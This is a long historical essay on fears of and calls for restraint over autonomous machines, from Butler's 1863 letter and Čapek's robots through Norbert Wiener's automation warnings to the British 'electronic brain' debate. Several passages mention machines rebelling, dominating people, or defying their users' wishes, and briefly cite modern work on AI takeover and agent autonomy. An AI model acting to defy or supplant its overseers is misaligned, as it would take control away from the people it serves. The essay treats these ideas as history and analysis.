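# Public Alarm and Calls for Caution over Autonomous Machines, from Cybernetics to Advanced AI

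## Machines that act on their own, and the fears they raised before 1945

An autonomous machine chooses its next action from what it senses or has learned, without a person directing each step. "Chooses" here means only that something inside the machine, rather than an operator, determines the action. Such machines have drawn public fear, expert warnings and demands for restraint since at least the 1860s. From the 1940s on, the objections concerned devices that existed or that engineers thought they could build, including self-regulating factories, electronic computers, conversation programs, industrial robots and automated weapons. The most recent objections concern advanced AI, meaning the most capable general AI systems of a given date and the more capable systems that people expect to follow them.

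People on both sides of the current debate over autonomous machines cite this history, some as a series of false alarms and others as a record of people who noticed the problem early. Judging between these views requires knowing what the machines could do and what the objectors claimed.

### Feedback, cybernetics and automation

Feedback is the use of the measured result of an action to correct the next action. A household thermostat is the usual example. If it is set to 20 degrees, a strip of two metals bends as the room cools, and at 19.5 degrees it closes an electrical contact, which starts the boiler. The strip bends back as the room warms, and at 20.5 degrees the contact opens and the boiler stops. If somebody leaves a window open, a timer that runs the boiler for an hour each morning leaves the room cold, whereas the thermostat keeps the boiler running until the strip is warm. Feedback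 can also work badly. Radiators stay hot after the boiler stops, so the room gets warmer than intended, and a control that reacts late and strongly may swing between too hot and too cold without settling.

The anti-aircraft predictor of the Second World War calculated where to aim a gun so that its shell would meet a moving aircraft. A bomber flying at 100 metres a second covers two kilometres in the 20 seconds that a shell might need to reach it, so the gun has to aim ahead of it. The crew, or later a radar set, tracked the aircraft and passed its direction and distance to the predictor, a calculating machine made of gears or electrical circuits. The machine worked out the aircraft's velocity v from successive readings and calculated its future position as P + vT, where P is its present position and T is the shell's time of flight. But T depends on the distance to that future position, so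 the machine had to adjust both values until they were consistent.

Motors then used feedback to turn the gun to the angle the predictor had calculated. If the gun stood at 40 degrees and the predictor gave 43, the 3-degree difference drove the motor until the gun reached 43. Tracking the aircraft worked the same way, with the gap between the line of sight and the target as the error. A pilot who turned would escape the shells already in the air, but new readings moved the aiming point for the next ones.

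Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, spent part of the Second World War designing a device to predict an aircraft's position from the statistics of its past path, but it never went into service. In 1948 he named the study of control and communication in animals and machines cybernetics, from the Greek for steersman. *The History of Digital Ethics* (Müller, 2022) dates the beginnings of cybernetics to shortly after the war, alongside Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication. The word automation, meaning the replacement of human operation and supervision of work by self-regulating machinery, dates from the same years.

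Self-regulating machines existed long before the vocabulary used to describe them. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) trace the idea back to Ktesibios of Alexandria, who built a water clock around 250 BCE with a regulator that held its flow steady. Their scale of autonomy for present-day software runs from programs whose course the AI model cannot affect to systems that write and run their own code, and they argue that the risk grows as people cede more control. The older machines fit near the bottom of such a scale. A thermostat controls when the boiler runs and a predictor controlled where the gun pointed, but people chose the temperature and the target.

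### Alarm, warning and call for caution

Alarm is fear that the public or the press expresses in news coverage, surveys or protests. A warning is an expert's reasoned claim that a machine may cause a specific harm. A call for caution is a demand to slow, limit, supervise or stop a development. The demand may be for a moratorium, an agreed temporary halt to research or deployment.

Alarm, warnings and calls for caution do not always occur together. In 1927 the Bishop of Ripon called for a halt to research without making a technical claim about any particular machine. Five years later Sir Alfred Ewing, an engineer, warned that machines had cost people their work, but he had no remedy to propose. The distinction matters when judging such statements in hindsight. A warning names a harm, so later events can show whether it was right, while alarm contains no prediction precise enough to check.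 A call for caution may have been sensible even if the harm never came, because the risk may have been serious enough to justify it.

The same questions apply to every case from the 1940s on: what the machine could do at the time, who objected and on what evidence, what they asked for, how the builders answered, and what followed. These questions fit the older fears less well, because some of those fears were about machines that did not exist.

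### Samuel Butler's letter of 1863

In June 1863 the *Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, published *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter signed "Cellarius". The writer was Samuel Butler, then a sheep farmer and later a novelist, who had been reading Charles Darwin. He begins by comparing the lever, wedge, screw and pulley with the engines of the *Great Eastern*, the giant steamship of the day. He observes that machines have advanced with "gigantic strides" while animals and plants have developed slowly.

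Butler then treats machines as a kingdom of life subject to selection, with people doing the selecting. They keep the better designs, discard the worse, and add parts that let machines regulate themselves. Meanwhile, more and more people spend their lives supplying the fuel and care that machines need. Butler supposes that machines will become dominant without a battle, and that people will eventually be to them what horses and dogs are to people, well kept and subordinate. He demands that every machine be destroyed at once. If readers object that society could no longer manage without machines, he replies that the servitude must already have begun.

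The letter is partly a joke, and Butler also argued the other side. In "Lucubratio Ebria", which follows the letter in the collection *Canterbury Pieces* (1914), he treats machines as extra limbs that extend the human body. He reworked the letter's idea for "The Book of the Machines" in his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), a link that Osborne's *In New Zealand, the young Samuel Butler suggests the Darwinian rise* also records. In the novel, the people of Erewhon have been persuaded by such reasoning to destroy nearly three centuries' worth of inventions.

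Butler's comparison of speeds is weaker evidence than he claims. Designers chose every improvement to the steam engine, and the rate of improvement doesn't show that the engine would develop goals of its own. His point about dependence is better because it doesn't require a machine with a will. Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, a classification of the ways AI could harm whole societies, credit Butler and the Czech playwright Karel Čapek with first recognising the danger, in fiction. They also make a version of the dependence argument, using the example of some ants that feed on acacia trees, lose the ability to digest anything else and end up guarding the tree. Wiener also returned to Butler in his dispute with the programmer Arthur Samuel around 1960.

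### Čapek's robots

Čapek published *R.U.R.* in 1920, and Prague audiences saw it the next year. The initials stand for Rossum's Universal Robots, a firm that makes artificial workers. Roslynn Haynes summarizes the plot in Literary Hub's *It's Been 100 Years and the Robots Still Haven't Taken Over*. Old Rossum, a physiologist, accidentally discovers a substance that behaves like living matter and sets out to make artificial beings to prove God unnecessary. His nephew sees a business opportunity and removes whatever a worker does not need from the design, including feeling. Domin, the manager, looks forward to a world without toil. The robots revolt and kill everyone except one man, whom they keep alive to rediscover the lost formula for making more robots.

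"Robot" comes from the Czech *robota*, meaning forced labour. Čapek credited his brother Josef with suggesting it, and productions of the play in New York in 1922 and London in 1923 introduced the word to English. Čapek's robots are made of artificial flesh, close to what later writers called androids, but in popular speech "robot" soon came to mean a metal man. Haynes reads the play as a comment on Henry Ford's moving assembly line, which fits the plot, since the robots begin as cheap labour and rebel only later.

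Not every story of the time had the machine rebel. In the Italian film *L'uomo meccanico* (1921), a criminal gang takes control of a mechanical man and uses it for robbery, so the danger comes from the people controlling it. By the end of the 1930s some writers were tired of stories about machines revolting. Isaac Asimov mocked what he called the "Frankenstein complex" and in 1942 gave his fictional robots three laws, in order of priority: do not harm people, obey them, preserve yourself. Haynes remarks in Literary Hub that later writers treated the laws as though they had validity of their own. The laws were a plot device, and no engineer in 1942 could have built a machine able to recognise harm.

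### The Bishop of Ripon's ten-year holiday

The best-known interwar call for a halt to scientific research came from E. A. Burroughs, the Bishop of Ripon. On Sunday 4 September 1927, he preached the customary sermon at the Leeds meeting of the British Association for the Advancement of Science, whose annual meeting was the main occasion on which British scientists addressed the public. Collins (1978), in *The British Association for the Advancement of Science and Public Attitudes*, quotes the sermon from the next day's *Times*. Burroughs suggested that "the sum of human happiness outside scientific circles would not necessarily be reduced" if all physics and chemistry laboratories closed for ten years, and joked that some of his listeners might lynch him for saying so. Laboratory staff could spend the time "recovering the lost art of getting on together".

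In a longer extract in the Auckland *Sun*, headlined *Bishop's Hint to Scientists*, Burroughs names aviation, wireless and television as things that could safely stay as they were. Television was on show the same week. According to Time's *At Leeds*, people in London watched the inventor John Logie Baird sitting in a dark room in Leeds, 200 miles away. Burroughs feared that human powers were growing faster than the wisdom to use them. He did not claim that these machines acted on their own, and none of them did.

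Many of the scientists who replied to the sermon answered points it had not made. Sir Arthur Keith, the Association's president, had just given an address defending Darwin. In Sun (Auckland)'s *No Rest* (1927), he takes the sermon for a bitter attack on that address and answers that science cannot rest because nothing can. The Spectator's *The British Association* (1927), an editorial that week, pointed out that the sermon did not mention Darwinism and that Bishop Burroughs had exempted physiological research from the holiday he proposed. The physicist Sir Oliver Lodge said that Burroughs reminded him of his grandmother, who had worried about trains going at 40 miles an hour.

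In a private letter of 1930, which Collins quotes, Burroughs protested that he had made the remark "with a broad smile". He was writing to the American physicist Robert Millikan, who had taken it seriously enough to answer in print. Millikan (1930) wrote that a society that let fear stop its search for truth might as well return to savagery, though he allowed that the bishop's views were "not so uncommon". Collins finds that from 1928 it was almost obligatory for the Association's president to spend part of his address reassuring the public about science. The historian Carroll Pursell, whom Collins cites, thinks the scientists either vastly overestimated the support for a moratorium or found it useful to keep arguing against an idea that had little support. If either explanation is right, the volume of replies may be an unreliable measure of public alarm.

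The bishop's proposal did not close any laboratories, but the idea lasted, and people kept arguing against it. In *No Holiday for Science*, a newspaper report of his 1936 address to the Royal Society, Sir William Bragg calls the suggestion "more ridiculous than ever" because no nation could risk such "intellectual disarmament". Keith had objected that science could not stop, whereas Bragg argued that a country which stopped would be at the mercy of those which did not. As late as 1946, *Values in Education* (Mozley, 1946), a reader's letter to *The Spectator*, corrected an article that had credited the proposed holiday to the Bishop of Bradford.

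### Machines and jobs between the wars

The Depression gave critics of science a more concrete complaint, technological unemployment, which is the loss of jobs to machines faster than new jobs appear. The number of people out of work in Britain reached 2,955,000 in January 1933, and many people blamed the engineers. Ewing, an engineer and the Association's president in 1932, devoted most of his address that year to the achievements of engineering. Near the end he conceded that mass production had taken away the craftsman's pleasure and many people's work. He said, "Where shall we look for a remedy? I cannot tell." A group of leading citizens in York, where he was speaking, asked him to write a guide for public action, and Collins reports that Ewing consulted his colleagues and then gave up. Rainald Brightman, who wrote many of the editorials in the journal *Nature*, confidently blamed society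 rather than the machines, because it had failed to organise itself to use what they produced.

American critics gave more specific examples. Kevles, in *Physicists and the revolt against science in the 1930's*, recounts that the economic writer Stuart Chase blamed sound films for putting ten thousand cinema musicians out of work. Critics also charged that the telephone company AT&T was eliminating thousands of operators' jobs by converting to dial exchanges, which was about as close as the period came to automation in the later sense. William Green, president of the American Federation of Labor, said that new industries had absorbed the workers displaced by machines in the 1920s, but that now there were no new industries. Early in 1933 a committee appointed by President Herbert Hoover warned of "grave maladjustments" unless social invention sped up or mechanical invention slowed down.

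Howard Scott's Technocracy movement, briefly famous in 1932, went furthest, predicting that rising productivity would bring permanent unemployment and perhaps the collapse of capitalism. Scott wanted technicians to run the economy from a central plan, with goods priced by the energy used to make them. He promised a 16-hour working week and a living standard ten times that of 1929. Reporters could not verify his account of his own life. Kevles judges that his theory ignored farming and the service trades and greatly oversimplified unemployment.

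The musicians' case is good evidence that a machine can eliminate the jobs in a trade, but poor evidence that machines caused the slump, which had thrown people out of work in every sort of occupation. Clergymen and other humanist critics revived the bishop's proposal for a moratorium in these years and got more attention for it than he had. Research did contract, but for lack of money. Congress cut the budgets of the federal scientific agencies by an average of 12.5 percent, and universities and industrial laboratories also cut back. Because the slump caused both the cuts and the unemployment, the period is a poor test of what a moratorium would have done. War orders ended mass unemployment in both countries in the early 1940s, which is evidence against Scott's claim that it would be permanent, but doesn't show how many of the displaced musicians and operators found work as good as what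 they had lost. The argument over jobs returned in the United States after 1955, when self-regulating machinery had begun to reach the factories.

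## Norbert Wiener's warnings about automatic factories, 1946 to 1951

Wiener was writing about factories without workers several years before the argument over machines and jobs returned. The gun predictor he had worked on calculated from readings and corrected itself as new ones came in, and he thought the same loop could run a car assembly line. Between 1946 and 1951 he tried to interest other scientists, a trade union and the general public in the consequences. He also refused to help the armed forces and the manufacturers who wanted his knowledge.

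### The refusal of military work

In 1940 the English mathematician G. H. Hardy wrote that real mathematics had no effect on war. Wiener, who considered Hardy a mentor, called this escapism. He thought an effective mathematician might end up arming somebody, however innocent his motives. Steve Heims, a physicist and Wiener's biographer, recounts the disagreement in his introduction to a 1989 reissue of Wiener's *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950).

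Late in 1946 a research scientist working on guided missiles at a large aircraft company asked Wiener for a paper he had written for the National Defense Research Committee, which directed much of the government's wartime weapons research. Wiener refused, and in January 1947 the *Atlantic Monthly* printed his reply as "A Scientist Rebels".

Scientists customarily gave information to anyone who seriously asked for it. Wiener argued that the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had made this custom dangerous. In his view, the atomic scientists had ended up giving unlimited power to the people they least trusted with it, and spreading information about a weapon now made its use practically certain. But he also opposed official secrecy, writing that if the wartime restrictions continued, scientists would lose all responsibility for their work and science itself would eventually die. He would decide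 for himself what to withhold, and he did not expect to publish anything more that could do damage "in the hands of irresponsible militarists". He asked only that other scientists learn of his decision and make their own.

Wiener's refusal kept very little from the missile builders. He admitted that the company could get the paper from the government, and he called his protest a formality. His main wartime report for the same committee came out as a book in 1949, as the biographers Flo Conway and Jim Siegelman record in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2015). He also overstated his case when he wrote that guided missiles could only kill foreign civilians and gave no protection at home. Armies can also fire them at attacking bombers, which his own predictor was designed to target.

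### Good and evil uses in *Cybernetics*

Wiener wrote *Cybernetics* in Mexico in 1947, and publishers in Paris and the United States released it together in October 1948. Part of its introduction circulates separately as *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics* (Wiener, 1948). There he explains that a fast computing machine could take its input from thermometers and photoelectric cells and use its output to drive motors, instead of taking in numbers and printing them out. It would then act as the central nervous system of an automatic plant.

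Wiener saw great possibilities for good and for evil in automatic factories. They would give people mechanical slaves without the cruelty of human slavery, but workers would have to compete with these machines. The first industrial revolution had devalued the human arm, since no labourer could live on a wage low enough to compete with a steam shovel. He expected the second to devalue the brain, at least for its "simpler and more routine decisions". The forum post *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment* quotes his warning that an average person would then have "nothing to sell that it is worth anyone's money to buy". His remedy was a society based on values other than buying and selling.

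*A brief etymology of cybernetics*, Tangherlini's letter to a physics magazine, draws attention to Wiener's remark that the founders of cybernetics were in a moral position that was "not very comfortable", because their work helped to concentrate power, and power ends up with the most unscrupulous. Some of his colleagues hoped that a better understanding of society would outweigh this harm, but Wiener called that "a very slight hope".

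Wiener did not think scientists could suppress the work. If they tried, they would leave it to "the most irresponsible and most venal of our engineers", a phrase the journalist Doug Hill quotes in Technology and Society. Wiener asked instead that the public understand where the research was heading and that scientists keep to fields far from war and exploitation, such as physiology. He had already spoken to one or two senior people in the Congress of Industrial Organizations, the federation to which the car workers' union belonged. Wiener reports that they were sympathetic but agreed with him that union officials knew how to handle disputes over wages and conditions and were unprepared for a question of this size.

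### Père Dubarle's governing machine

On 28 December 1948, about ten weeks after the book appeared, *Le Monde* printed a review by Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican friar with a strong interest in logic. *Règne machinal* (2021), a pamphlet by the French technology critics Pièces et main d'œuvre, reprints the review. Dubarle thought the new machines were probably more important than the atomic bomb. He grouped the calculators with gun predictors, chess machines and machines that might run a bank, because all of them collected information and turned it into knowledge or decisions. He then asked whether a machine could do the same for a whole state.

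He argued that a governing machine would have to work with probabilities, because human behaviour is uncertain. The anti-aircraft predictor already did this when it estimated where a pilot under fire would fly. A machine could also choose the best move, at least within limits, as a chess machine would show, and the mathematician John von Neumann had analysed games in a way that might extend to politics. A state with such a machine would become the best-informed player in every field and the only coordinator of them all. It could then, without violence, leave everyone else to choose between almost immediate ruin and cooperation with its plan.

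A pilot has only a few options in the 20 seconds before a shell arrives, and the rules of chess stay fixed, so neither example shows that a machine could predict a country. Dubarle himself recognized that the rules of human affairs change as people react to results, and he pointed to the Gallup poll's failure to predict President Truman's re-election the month before. As far as he could judge, predictions would be stable only if most people were unaware of what was happening, while better-informed players exploited them, or if they willingly handed control to a few leaders.

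In *La machine à gouverner*, a historian's study of the review, Triclot (2010) notes that hardly any true computers existed when Dubarle wrote, and certainly none in France. Triclot finds that the French soon adopted the idea without the fear, and came to see the computer as a tool for managing organisations rationally. Dubarle himself joined a cybernetics society in 1950 and later sat on a committee of the French operational research society, whose field was the mathematics of planning and decisions.

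Wiener discussed the review at length in *The Human Use of Human Beings*. He argued that the danger was that a person or a group would use governing machines to control everybody else, or that leaders would come to treat people as if they were as predictable as the machines' calculations required. He did not fear that the governing machine would take control by itself, because it was far too crude. The danger he described is closer to the criminal gang in *L'uomo meccanico* than to Čapek's rebels, and it doesn't depend on the machine predicting well.

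### The letter to Walter Reuther

In 1949 a leading industrial corporation asked Wiener whether it should start making servo-mechanisms, devices that use feedback to control movement. He turned the request down. On 13 August he wrote about it to Walter Reuther, president of the United Automobile Workers, in a letter now online as *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther* (Wiener, 1949).

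In the letter, Wiener set out the technical advice he had declined to give. The company should build a small, cheap, fast computing machine and connect it to instruments that measured what was happening in the plant. The machine would turn shafts to move the equipment. Other sensors would report the position of each shaft back to the machine so that it could correct errors, as the gun motor had. Engineers would adapt the machine to a particular factory by "taping" it, which meant giving it a program. This was skilled work, but the machine itself could stay the same from one factory to the next, so a manufacturer could mass-produce it. Wiener thought the machine would undoubtedly lead to the factory without employees, and he gave the car assembly line as an example.

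Wiener guessed that the crisis would come in ten to twenty years. If a war took workers into the armed forces, industry might make a concentrated effort to replace them with machines, and large-scale unemployment could follow within two years.

Wiener's example, the car factory, was a hard one to automate. In *Forces of Production*, a history of automation in American industry, Noble explains that automatic control came first to the making of liquids and gases, which flow through pipes from one operation to the next. Dairies of the 1930s already had controls that sent milk back if it had not reached the right temperature. A car factory also has to move and position thousands of solid parts, and Wiener wrote little in his letter about how a machine would do that. His guess at the timing was better for refineries. The first digital computer designed for controlling a plant went into Texaco's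 refinery at Port Arthur in March 1959, though at first such computers commonly just printed instructions for human operators.

Wiener suggested that the union could either help make the machines and secure the profits for an organisation that worked for the benefit of labour, or seek to suppress the ideas completely. He would support either policy loyally and wanted no payment. If Reuther was interested, Wiener would share his technical and social ideas with the union and send the relevant chapters of his next book. If not, Wiener would probably have to look for an honest employer with a liberal labour policy, though he admitted that he knew of none strong enough to keep control of the results.

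By Wiener's own reasoning, suppression was a weak option. He had written the year before that it would only hand the work to worse people, and he warned Reuther that the ideas were "very much in the air". Joint ownership was a more serious proposal because it accepted that the machines would come and dealt with who would profit. But Wiener did not explain how a union would raise the money to build computers, or what would protect workers outside the union.

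Reuther replied by telegram within days that he was deeply interested and wanted to meet once his negotiations with the Ford Motor Company were over. SNAC's archive record *Norbert Wiener papers, 1949-1952* lists a folder of correspondence about the long-range effects of automated manufacturing that runs to 1952. Nothing came of either course, and a paper quoted in *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment* concludes that Wiener's approaches to labour never produced the coordinated planning he thought necessary. Reuther did, however, testify about automation before Congress in 1955.

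### An article that *The New York Times* did not print

Also in 1949, Lester Markel, Sunday editor of *The New York Times*, invited Wiener to describe "what the ultimate machine age is likely to be". According to *Norbert Wiener* (dusan, 2013), a post on the archive site Monoskop, Markel was dissatisfied with the draft and Wiener rewrote it, but the paper never ran it. Gizmodo's *The Lost 1949 Essay That Predicted The Computerized World We Live In* says the *Times* asked for two rewrites. Two rewrites would fit the label "version 3" on the eight-page typescript in the archives of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *The Machine Age* (Wiener, 1949). Anders Fernstedt, an independent scholar, came across the typescript there in December 2012 while researching the philosopher Karl Popper, and the *Times* published extracts the next year.

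The article repeats the economic warning that the new machines would bring "an industrial revolution of unmitigated cruelty" if employers went on valuing people as the factory system did. Wiener separately claims that machines will do what we ask of them, not what we ought to ask. He illustrates this with W. W. Jacobs's horror story "The Monkey's Paw", an example that Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* highlights from the typescript. In the story, a father wishes for £200 on a magic paw and gets the money as compensation when machinery at work kills his son. The paw grants the wish exactly as he worded it, without the conditions he failed to mention.

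Even a machine with no independence can cause this sort of harm by carrying out a badly chosen instruction. Wiener had a further worry about machines that learn from experience. In the extract that Vice reprints, he writes that each degree of independence given to such a machine is "a degree of possible defiance of our wishes". Few learning machines existed in 1949, and none did industrial work, so he was reasoning about such machines in general and had no failures to report. He developed the argument in a 1960 paper, to which Arthur Samuel replied.

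Wiener's request in the article was vaguer than the one in the letter. He asked readers to be humble about their new powers and to use them humanely and intelligently. He may have been right, but this gave readers in 1949 no specific action to take.

### The economic argument of *The Human Use of Human Beings*

The book that Wiener had promised Reuther appeared in 1950. It explained cybernetics without the mathematics and repeated an argument from the letter. Wiener wrote that the automatic machine is the precise economic equivalent of slave labour, whether or not it has feelings, and that anyone who competes with slave labour must accept the economic conditions of slave labour.

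Suppose a machine costs $6,000 a year to own and run, and does the work of three people who each earn $3,000. The employer saves $3,000 a year by replacing them. The three workers could keep their jobs only by accepting less than $2,000 each. If the machine's cost later falls to $3,000, they would have to accept less than $1,000. The cost of the machine sets a ceiling on wages for the same work, and as machines get cheaper, that ceiling eventually falls below what a person can live on.

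Wiener predicted that automatic factories would cause unemployment that would make the depression of the 1930s "seem a pleasant joke". He thought the resulting slump might ruin many industries, possibly including those that had automated, presumably because people without wages buy very little.

Economists usually reply that lower costs create work elsewhere. *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment* borrows an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI. If a hot dog takes two units of labour and a bun takes one, 30 units make ten of each. If automation cuts the labour for a hot dog to one unit, some workers can move from hot dogs to buns, and the same 30 units make 15 of each without anyone having to lose their job.

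A commenter on the post objects that Wiener had in mind machines that could do any job open to a person of average ability, for less than a living wage. In that case a machine would make the bun more cheaply too. Some employment would still be possible in theory, but not necessarily at a wage anyone could live on, which was Wiener's point about slavery. The effect on workers therefore depends heavily on how many kinds of work the machines can take over, and how quickly. The machine Wiener described to Reuther read instruments and turned shafts. It was good evidence that some factory workers would lose their jobs, but much weaker evidence for a slump worse than that of the 1930s, and no such slump came in the following decade.

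Newspapers turned the warning into alarm. The *Brooklyn Daily Eagle* began its report on 18 August 1950, two months into the Korean War, with "If Russia doesn't ruin us the robots will" (reprinted by Afflictor). It described Moscow and the "mechanical brains" as possible unwitting allies in bringing the United States a decade or more of ruin. The report drew on Wiener's reasoning about a wartime labour shortage. He had presented that to Reuther as one of two cases, and his main guess was the other, slower one.

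### The editions of 1950 and 1954

Most later readers know the book from its second edition, which appeared in 1954. Heims compares the two editions in his introduction. In the first, Wiener said he was writing to explain what machines could do and to warn against their "purely selfish exploitation". He called the book a protest against the inhuman use of human beings, and he attacked organisations in which all orders come from above and no information comes back from below, an ideal he attributed to fascists and to strong men in business and government.

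The second edition is tidier and more philosophical. Its preface makes the statistical physics of Willard Gibbs the theme of the book. It omits the long passages on running out of oil, copper and tin. It also omits most of the original ending, in which Wiener had compared the FBI, in its new role of political censor, to the Soviet secret police, and called loyalty oaths for teachers and the hearings of congressional committees a new inquisition. It keeps the prediction of mass unemployment, but Wiener added that he had since met groups of business managers, had found many of them aware of the social dangers, and was less pessimistic than he had been in 1950.

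Heims connects the milder tone with the political climate of 1954, when the government held hearings on the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had urged delay in building the hydrogen bomb, and labelled him a security risk. Heims finds it unsurprising that a publisher would prefer a different focus that year. This is plausible, but he offers no letter or other direct evidence of pressure. He also notes that Wiener was busy with other projects, took little interest in the revision and must have agreed to the changes.

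### Whom Wiener reached

Wiener had many readers, but he struggled to persuade the people who could have acted on what he wrote. Triclot reports that *Cybernetics* went through five printings in six months, surprising both Wiener and his publishers. When Heims later asked mathematicians and scientists about Wiener's social concerns, the typical answer, which Hill quotes in *Technology and Society*, was that he was a great mathematician but an eccentric, and that they couldn't take him seriously outside his own field. Conway and Siegelman write in *IEEE Technology and Society Magazine* that people at the time considered his unemployment forecast overblown.

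The objection about expertise is somewhat persuasive against his economics, but much less so against his account of what a computer connected to instruments and motors could do, which was his own subject. Wiener in turn complained about engineers who never thought beyond the machine. "The idol is the gadget", he said in 1950, a remark that Sueiro Bal, an archivist at New York Public Radio, has preserved.

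In a BBC talk on 30 April 1951, Wiener presented British listeners with his comparison of the cost of machines and the cost of labourers. In May the BBC began a series of five talks on automatic calculating machines by British specialists, including Alan Turing. Jones (2016), in *Brains, Tortoises, and Octopuses*, finds that all but one said little about hardware and concentrated on ideas such as programs, data and subroutines. They also touched on what a computer program could and could not do in principle.

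## Electronic brains and mechanical tortoises in Britain, 1946 to 1952

The BBC talks of May and June 1951 came late in an argument about whether a computer was an "electronic brain". The argument began with an after-dinner speech on 31 October 1946, when Admiral Viscount Mountbatten addressed some 450 members and guests of the British Institution of Radio Engineers at the Savoy Hotel in London. Mountbatten, who had commanded the Allied forces in South East Asia, was the Institution's new president and had spent eight years as a naval wireless specialist.

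### Mountbatten's "revolution of the mind"

The British Institution of Radio Engineers (1946) printed the speech in its journal. Mountbatten said that some electronic devices saved labour, such as a plough steered from a distance, and others saved thought, such as a machine for sorting fingerprints. He expected the thought-saving machines to lead to an "Electronic Brain" resembling the back part of the human brain, which controls breathing and balance without conscious effort. It would take in information about the machinery it controlled and supply an "intelligent" link between that information and the action needed. People would still give the overall directions.

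This was close to the automatic plant that Wiener described in *Cybernetics* two years later. Mountbatten's example, however, was ENIAC, an American calculating machine with 18,000 valves that used as much power as 100 electric radiators. ENIAC could calculate the path of a projectile in four seconds, which took a mathematician about ten days, but it didn't control any machinery. Mountbatten added that designers were working on machines with "choice and judgment", and that one of these could play "a rather mediocre game of chess".

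Mountbatten said the industrial revolution had released forces before people were ready to control them, and that if this happened again "only disaster can result". He did not say what the disaster would be, so later events could hardly test his warning. He wanted scientists to stop disclaiming responsibility for the results of their inventions, but he did not ask anyone to slow down. He offered the scientists on his own wartime planning staff as a model of that responsibility.

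*The Times* used the headline "An Electronic Brain" the next day. In New Zealand, the *Press*, which had printed Samuel Butler's letter in 1863, ran a short report titled *An "Electronic Brain"* (1946). The report kept Mountbatten's rebuke to scientists but left out his sentence about disaster. It also left out the word "mediocre", so readers learned only that a machine could be made to play chess.

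Other newspapers were much less restrained. The Oxford University Press blog article *Alan Turing and evil Artificial Intelligence* collects phrases from the late 1940s and early 1950s. One paper feared that "the controlled monster" would become "the monster in control", and others predicted that people would become "degenerate serfs" or die out. When the National Physical Laboratory displayed a pilot model of its ACE computer, the press found it "pretty nearly as frightening as the atom bomb". These phrases show that some journalists wrote alarming copy, but a collection of the most striking examples can't establish how common such copy was.

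Journalists also reported machines as finished before they were. In October 1947 the Wanganui Chronicle's *Mechanical Brain* (1947) announced that Maurice Wilkes had completed a two-ton brain at Cambridge that could solve problems "too complicated for the human mind". Wilkes's computer, EDSAC, first ran in May 1949, and at first it typically broke down every few minutes.

### Hartree's objection to the word "brain"

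Douglas Hartree, a Cambridge mathematician who had recently used ENIAC on a visit to the United States, wrote to *The Times* to reject the term "electronic brain". The paper printed his letter on 7 November 1946 under a headline that called the term misleading. Hartree's reason was that the machines "can only do precisely what they are instructed to do" by their operators (quoted in Gonçalves, *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, 2024).

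Two days later Sir Charles Darwin, director of the National Physical Laboratory and grandson of the naturalist, announced the ACE on the BBC. He hoped it would correspond to "a rather higher level of the brain" than the American machines did. Darwin, whose laboratory was building the computer, was thus making the comparison that Hartree wanted to discourage. He gave the modest evidence that the ACE would be able to take one course if the result of a calculation was greater than, say, 7, and another if it was not.

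Hartree described the same ability in his own BBC talk that December and called it "a limited amount of judgement", but he still objected to "brain" because the programmer had to work out every possible course in advance. If the instructions are to subtract 3 from any result greater than 7 and add 5 to any other, the machine turns 9 into 6 and 4 into 9. It chooses between the two operations without help, but a person wrote both of them.

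According to *Passed the Turing Test* (Gonçalves, 2024), Hartree reassured the public that computers would automate labour but not thought. Alan Turing, the mathematician who had designed the ACE, disagreed. In a lecture in February 1947 he said that "the masters", who planned the calculations, were liable to be replaced as well as "the servants", who fed the machine and attended to it. The word "computer" could still mean a person, usually a woman, who did calculations for a living. Gonçalves finds that Turing was the only computer pioneer who saw that the machines would soon take over this work.

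### Grey Walter's tortoises

W. Grey Walter studied the electrical activity of the brain at the Burden institute in Bristol. In 1948 and 1949 he built small battery-powered vehicles that he called tortoises. Each had a photocell to detect light, a switch that closed when its body struck something, and two electric motors, one to drive it and the other to steer, but no computer.

With no light in view, the steering motor kept turning the front wheel about a vertical axis, so the tortoise wandered in loops. The photocell above this wheel swept the room as the wheel turned. When it caught a light, the tortoise steered straight for it. If the tortoise drifted off course, the photocell lost the light and the sweep began again. Close to the lamp, the strong light made the tortoise turn away. If it struck an obstacle, the touch switch made it move backwards and forwards until it was free.

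Suppose a stool stands between a tortoise and a lamp. The tortoise heads for the lamp, bumps into the stool, shuffles about until it gets clear, then heads for the light again. To someone watching, it looks like an animal that wants to reach the lamp and works out a way past the stool. Nothing in the machine represents a lamp or a stool. The apparent purpose comes from feedback, because each movement changes what the photocell and the switch detect, and those readings determine the next movement. The behaviour also depends on the surroundings, since a tortoise in an empty, dark room just goes round in loops. The historian Andrew Pickering, whom Jones cites in his study of the BBC talks, points out that even someone who knew every component often had to run the tortoise to find out what it would do.

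Walter had promised much more than this. In a BBC talk on 25 February 1948, a few weeks before he began building the tortoises, he described a "mechanical pet" that would moan pitifully in the cold and damp. In the evening it would come out from under the sofa to sit by the fire, and if it heard a loud noise it would run back and hide until somebody whistled softly. It would notice the doorbell, prefer women to men and give intruders electric shocks. He challenged anyone to tell, without prolonged observation, whether it was alive. None of the tortoises he built could do all this, and those of 1948 and 1949 responded only to light and touch. In this case the exaggeration came from the inventor himself rather than from journalists.

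### Jefferson's Lister Oration

Geoffrey Jefferson, professor of neurosurgery at Manchester, answered the enthusiasts in his Lister Oration, "The Mind of Mechanical Man", at the Royal College of Surgeons on 9 June 1949. He would not agree that "machine equals brain" until a machine had composed a sonnet or a concerto from its own thoughts and feelings, rather than by arranging symbols by chance.

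Jefferson gave several reasons why he thought machines were far from this. He argued that nerve impulses are partly chemical and depend on continuously varying quantities, whereas a digital computer works in separate steps. He added that sex hormones affect how animals behave, and machines have none. He also quoted Descartes on the parrot, which repeats what someone has taught it and never uses words to express a thought of its own. Jefferson thought speech marked the great leap from the highest animals to human beings.

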